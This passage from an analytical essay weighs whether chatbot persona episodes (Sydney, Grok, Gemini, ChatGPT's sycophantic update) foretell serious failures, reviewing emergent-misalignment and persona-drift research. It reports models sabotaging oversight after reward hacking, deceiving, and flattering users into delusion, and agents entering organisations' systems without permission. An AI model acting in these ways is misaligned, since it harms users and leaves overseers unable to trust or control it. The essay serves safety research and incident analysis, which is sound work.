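A tracker could give each incident separate scores for actual harm and potential severity. Readers could then find harmless events that nearly became disasters without confusing them with actual disasters. CSET's first scale makes this impossible because it combines actual and potential harm. If the potential-severity score were based on the questions used in aviation, raters would also have to name a possible outcome and the barriers to it, which the OECD's "plausibly" wording does not require.

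The most serious objection is that such ratings are speculative. The NRC's analysts have a detailed risk model of each plant. A second analyst reviews every potential precursor, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on an event that passes the threshold. An outsider who rates a chatbot usually has only a few screenshots and a company statement. The rater may not know whether the product had a filter or whether it would have caught the next message.

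Two raters could defend very different severity scores for Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy. One might think the most credible outcome was fright, because most people who received the message would be shaken and nothing more. The other might choose suicide, reasoning that only luck kept the message from reaching someone in crisis. Aviation's method gives the second rater some support, because its definitions of how far an event has escalated leave out luck. But the method also bases the score on the most credible outcome, which favours the first rater.

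The low agreement between experts in the MIT tracker's pilot study is another reason for doubt, because raters will probably disagree more about harm they have to imagine than about harm described in reports. ICAO claims that the aviation method reduces subjectivity, but the guide does not report how often assessors agree, and those assessors know their airline's barriers.

Alarm is easier to prevent. Asking raters for the most credible outcome, rather than the worst one they can think of, avoids much of it. If they chose the worst, almost every chatbot episode would be rated a potential suicide or massacre. Grimsey, an aviation safety consultant, similarly observes that rating the worst credible outcome would put every airline event in the top row of the grid. A tracker should also display the state of the barriers next to the score, because "major, with effective barriers" is less likely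 to frighten a newspaper reader than "potentially major" alone.

Adding a field to existing records would not increase their number. The database would grow only if its editors began admitting events for their potential harm, and they could screen those events with little effort before analysing them. The NRC's contractor gives about 100 to 200 reports a year a full initial review against a list of criteria. About 85 per cent of all reports drop out at that stage, leaving a few dozen at most for the more laborious analysis. A comparable list for chatbots might include whether the system could act without approval, whether a safeguard had failed and whether the same thing had happened before.

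The language models that score actual harm could easily add a potential severity for every incident in the database, but these scores could easily be wrong because they would rest on guesses about barriers that the reports do not mention. The field would therefore need an "unknown" option, which would often be the right answer for persona episodes.

On balance, the field is worth adding if raters fill it in only where a source describes what the system could do and what prevented worse harm, and if they keep the result separate from the score for actual harm. It would be most useful for agents, because their permissions and actions are often on record. For a chatbot that can only talk, it would usually confirm that the event was not close to anything terrible.

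That would be accurate, but it would leave out what the episode might reveal about the model. Sydney's threat could have a low potential severity and still be a precursor, if models with a serious fault make such threats much more often than models without one. To record this, a tracker would need data on how often the behaviour occurs in that system and in comparable ones, and the logs that could provide it belong to the developers.

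## The evidence on whether persona episodes foretell worse failures

Outsiders don't know how often chatbots without a fault produce persona episodes, but researchers can partly avoid this problem by creating the fault themselves. They train one copy of a model on bad examples and another on good ones, so they know which copy is faulty when they compare how the two behave.

### Narrow training and broad harm

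Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and his co-authors discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then answered prompts unrelated to programming with instructions for users to electrocute themselves and calls for human eradication. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also reports praise for Nazis, so some of the output resembled Grok's posts.

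Training on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model misbehave more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. The copies trained on wrong answers in one field misbehaved in others. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct answers did not misbehave.

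Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and then the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the harmful copies removed most of the misbehaviour.

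Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Later training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

This is the best laboratory support for the precursor claim, because the researchers changed the persona feature and the harm changed with it. Two other studies found similar effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in well-behaved models by strengthening single features, and traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction (a pattern of internal activity that goes with a character) during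 fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent.

The link is complicated, though. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the whole model instead of a small add-on, and pushing the model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the same insecure code strengthened the persona under one training method and weakened it under another. The same bad data might therefore produce a visible change of character in one company's model and none in another's.

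### Nasty answers from harmless training

All these experiments test whether a known cause produces the symptom. Someone who sees Sydney threaten a student has to infer the cause from the symptom, and that inference depends partly on how often harmless training produces the same symptom.

Fine-tuning a model on odd but innocuous examples sometimes leads it to give misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. After it learned unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. After it learned to talk about excrement, 4.52 per cent did. If a model with harmful training gave nasty answers 10 per cent of the time and one with merely odd training did so 5 per cent of the time, a single nasty answer would only double the odds that the training was harmful.

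The measurements are also shaky. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different automated judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Once they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery that other researchers had reported largely disappeared. They also found that the internal signs they tracked did not consistently rise and fall with bad behaviour.

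Other controls seem to support the precursor claim better. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained copies on the same questions with good answers, and these copies hardly changed. But a real chatbot learns from an enormous mixture of material, some of it strange, so neither a control trained only on good answers nor one trained only on bad taste represents a sound commercial product well.

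### How far a warning reaches

Even a real warning may apply only to a narrow range of situations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 prompts were, inside the original model, to the harmful data later used to fine-tune it. The closer a prompt was to that data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). Li and colleagues grouped the prompts and reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, so the −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harm in any single answer.

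Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil. Those models averaged a correlation of only −0.08, compared with about −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

Li and colleagues' result is compatible with the toxic persona feature if some prompts bring the persona out more than others. But if they are right, Gemini's attack on Vidhay Reddy is mainly evidence of risk in similar conversations, and much weaker evidence of what an agent might do with a company's files.

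Domingues and colleagues tested the reach of a warning more directly. They compared the score that most studies use, based on eight open-ended questions, with separate measurements of eight bad behaviours. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the possible increase had taken place:

Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rose from 10 to 28 per cent would score 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. Across the fine-tuned models, the eight-question score explained 76 per cent of the variation in abusive content and 79 per cent in hostility to humans, but only 28 per cent in deception. Two of the datasets scored zero on the eight questions, yet one increased discrimination by 0.18 and the other deception by 0.31.

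Persona episodes mostly consist of abuse, threats and hostile talk. On these figures, general hostility predicts more hostility fairly well but is a poor predictor of deception, which would probably matter more in a system that handles money or code. The study did not test long conversations or tool use, so it leaves open whether chatbots that are rude in conversation are dangerous when they act as agents.

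Its results also varied widely between models. The two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, with average shifts of 0.079 and 0.001. Newer models may be more robust, although the fine-tuning method modified only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which could explain its score. Either way, results from GPT-4o in 2025 may not apply to current products.

### Harm without a change of character

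A polite chatbot can also have a serious fault. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed the road trip in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation looked almost perfectly behaved on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer as Python code, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also made a model trained on insecure code look well behaved, but code-related prompts could still bring the misbehaviour back.

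This result should worry companies that repair a persona episode. Stopping the behaviour in the conversations where users noticed it may remove the fault, or may leave a fault that could still appear in a situation nobody has tested.

What a chatbot writes about itself is also an unreliable sign. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each.

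| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on security advice gave harmful answers at least as readily as any of the others, yet it always chose the flattering description of itself. Its numerical self-ratings did move somewhat towards misalignment. The experiment is evidence that a model can give harmful answers without describing itself as menacing. It did not test a harmless model that claims to have a dark side, so it does not show how seriously to take Sydney's stated wish to be free.

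Wang and colleagues report a case closer to an agent's work. They rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. One scored zero on their main misalignment test but was more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature had become more active. In other experiments, that feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the test detected any misalignment. A developer who monitored such features might get a warning earlier than users could. But the signal was easier to find in these experiments because Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour to look for and compared models before and after a short period of training.

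### Drift in long conversations

Fine-tuning experiments change the model itself, but in many persona episodes the same unchanged model behaves normally in one conversation and strangely in the next. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals anyone can inspect.

The researchers had three models play 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the models' internal activity in each. The difference between the average activity for these roles and the average for a model's usual manner gave them a scale, the Assistant Axis, of how far the model had moved from its normal character. Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to normal in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like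 conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift predicts harm by giving a model a role and an unrelated question, then following up with a harmful request. The further the model had moved from its normal character on the first turn, the more often it complied on the second. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. The role itself also mattered, since a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

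In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually claimed a special relationship with a distressed user and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's internal activity from drifting too far along the scale, and this time the model recognised the distress. The same technique reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent across a set of prompts that used a persona to extract them.

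These experiments come closest to an ordinary persona episode. They support the precursor claim only within a conversation, where a model that has left its usual character is more likely to do harm. They don't establish that a product with one strange conversation will later fail in a different way. The experiments also used simulated users and models that had no tools to misuse and were not among the most capable available.

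### The causes that companies gave

Microsoft's explanation for Sydney, that long sessions could lead the chatbot astray, fits the research on drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Roose's questions about a shadow self also resemble the prompts that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and his request for a garden rake briefly restored the helpful voice, as practical requests tended to do. Sydney's return to declaring its love fits those experiments less well, because in them the user's latest message largely determined how far the model had drifted.

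xAI gave the most detailed explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of how it found the culprits by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions to see when the behaviour stops. One of the lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

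Those lines could explain why Grok became offensive and echoed extremists, but none of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic content had to come from elsewhere, such as the posts it was answering or its training. Czopek concluded that both Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI's published instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims may also have contributed.

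The other explanations have similar gaps.

| Episode | Reported cause | Repair | What the cause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Long sessions | Limit on turns | Why long sessions led to threats and love, not just confusion |
| Grok | Update that restored old instructions | Removed the code and reworked the system | Why those instructions led to praise of Hitler |
| Gemini loops | "Infinite looping bug" | Google said it was working on a fix | Why the text that repeated was self-loathing |

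A looping bug can explain why Gemini called itself a disgrace 86 times, but not why it did so the first time. Such explanations are still useful, though. If removing a few lines of Grok's instructions reliably stops the behaviour, the episode is much weaker evidence that the model is hostile regardless of its instructions. Giving the same lines to other companies' models would test this further. If those models became rude but nothing worse, the fault would lie partly in Grok.

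A specific cause can also make the episode stronger evidence of poor release checks. Suppose that 2 per cent of updates contain a serious behavioural fault, and that good checks catch 90 per cent of these faults while weak checks catch 50 per cent. An update then has a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching users with a fault under good checks and 1 per cent under weak ones. If a company's checks initially seemed equally likely to be good or weak, one faulty release would raise the probability that they are weak to five in six. A long run of uneventful updates would lower that figure somewhat.

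Repairing the update does not improve the checks. xAI's faulty code was live for 16 hours, and the bad replies apparently continued for some hours after the company noticed them on the morning of 8 July. Grok's later mass production of sexualised images had a different mechanism, because users asked for the images. If the two failures share a cause, it is more likely to be the company's lack of caution about what it releases than a Nazi character in the model.

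### A flattering update and later allegations

Another episode, almost the opposite of Sydney's threats, led OpenAI to describe its release checks in unusual detail. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became excessively agreeable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. Although the chatbot was friendly, the change fits the definition of a persona episode because it departed from the intended manner across many conversations.

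OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the chatbot's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the problem. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

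The standard tests had gone well, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a release. The episode had a specific, repairable cause, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also revealed a weakness in the checks.

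Much graver allegations followed, including the murder-suicide that the OECD's monitor recorded in August 2025 and the reported hospitalisations and deaths in Gomez and colleagues' psychological-harm case. ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before the murder-suicide. OpenAI admitted that its April update had done something very similar, so the April episode could be read as a warning of the murder-suicide.

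That sequence has at least three possible explanations. The update might have harmed people during the few days it was live. The versions before and after it might have had a weaker form of the same fault, perhaps because they too learned to please users, in which case the April episode was a true precursor. It could also be a coincidence, since some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will have a mental-health crisis in any month whatever the chatbot does.

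Neither OpenAI's admission about how the model behaved nor an allegation in a news report or lawsuit establishes that the model injured anyone. To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need the dates of the conversations, the model version that produced each reply, and the person's history before using the model. Replaying the user's messages to several versions, as Lu and colleagues did with simulated users, would show whether the update made the replies worse, but not what a different reply would have changed in the person's life.

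Gemini told Reddy to die in November 2024, and the family of Jonathan Gavalas later alleged that it had encouraged his suicide. Unless someone finds a common cause, little connects the two events beyond the product and the subject of death. Gemini insulted Reddy without warning, whereas it allegedly convinced Gavalas that they were in love.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

In the worst AI failures of 2026, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, agents under evaluation entered the computer systems of real organisations without permission. If persona episodes are a good warning sign of serious failures, one might expect the agents' developers to have had more of these episodes beforehand than other developers.

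The five episodes (Tay, Sydney, the message to Reddy, Grok and Gemini's loops) do not fit that expectation well. None involved an Anthropic model. Sydney ran on OpenAI's technology, but more than three years and many models earlier. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which is not one of the five, came somewhat closer in time, though excessive agreeableness does not obviously foreshadow breaking into computers. Google and xAI, whose chatbots produced three of the five episodes, did not make these disclosures.

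This is evidence against the claim that serious failures normally follow public persona episodes, but only weak evidence against the more modest claim that an episode raises the probability of a serious failure. A warning sign can be useful even if it is absent before most failures, and a handful of companies is far too small a sample to show a correlation or rule one out. The five episodes are only the best known, and a systematic search might find others in these models. Companies also differ in how much they test agents and how much they publish, so a developer that disclosed no intrusion may have looked less hard.

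Behaviour closer to the eventual failure, such as earlier attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, would probably have been a better warning. The model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for cheating became more deceptive without becoming openly malicious in conversation, which supports this view.

### Warnings that people remember

After an accident, people look for missed warning signs and usually find some, but they rarely look at systems that showed the same signs and never failed. The invented figures below describe 200 chatbot versions over a year.

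| Versions | Later serious failure | No serious failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a persona episode | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| 160 without one | 16 | 144 | 10% |

The episodes did not predict failures, because versions without an episode failed just as often. A journalist could still write four alarming articles about ignored warnings, and every fact in them would be true. Seeing that the episodes predicted nothing requires counting the versions that failed and those that did not, both with and without an episode, but the 36 versions that had an episode and then behaved well attract no attention.

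The same caution applies to OpenAI's testers, whose unease about the April update looks perceptive now. To know whether such unease reliably predicts problems, OpenAI would have to check how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine.

The bias can also work in the other direction. If a company responds to an episode by fixing the fault, no serious failure follows, and the episode looks like a false alarm. Episodes that companies act on will therefore seem to predict serious failures less well than episodes they ignore.

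### The missing study

A convincing test would follow model families from release, before anyone knew which would have trouble. Researchers would treat each version as a separate case, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. For each version, they would record persona episodes in, say, the first three months and serious failures in the following year. They would have to define both in advance, and the people classifying the failures should not know which versions had produced episodes.

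Press reports would be a poor source for the counts. Companies would need to search a random sample of conversations from every version in the same way and report episodes per million conversations, while protecting users' privacy. The comparison would also have to adjust for the number of users, the tools available to the model and the amount of testing, since both kinds of event are more likely to occur and be noticed in a popular, heavily tested agent.

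Repairs are harder to deal with because once a developer withdraws a version after an episode, that version can't fail in public. Counting it as a success would make the episode look harmless. One solution is to keep a copy of the unrepaired version and run it through the same isolated tests as the others.

The largest obstacle is the small number of cases. If 2 per cent of versions without persona episodes and 4 per cent of versions with them later had a serious failure, a study would need about 1,100 versions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There may not be that many distinct versions of major chatbots. Versions from one family also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. A more common outcome, such as an unauthorised action in a standard test, would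 require fewer versions. If the rates were 10 and 30 per cent, about 60 versions in each group would be enough.

That smaller study could begin in a laboratory, using the 104 fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues have already made with different mixtures of faults. One team could hold long, ordinary conversations with each model and count its departures from its normal character, and a second team could give the same models tools and count their harmful actions. If the models that behaved strangely in conversation were no more likely than the others to misuse the tools, the case for treating persona episodes as precursors of agent failures would be much weaker.
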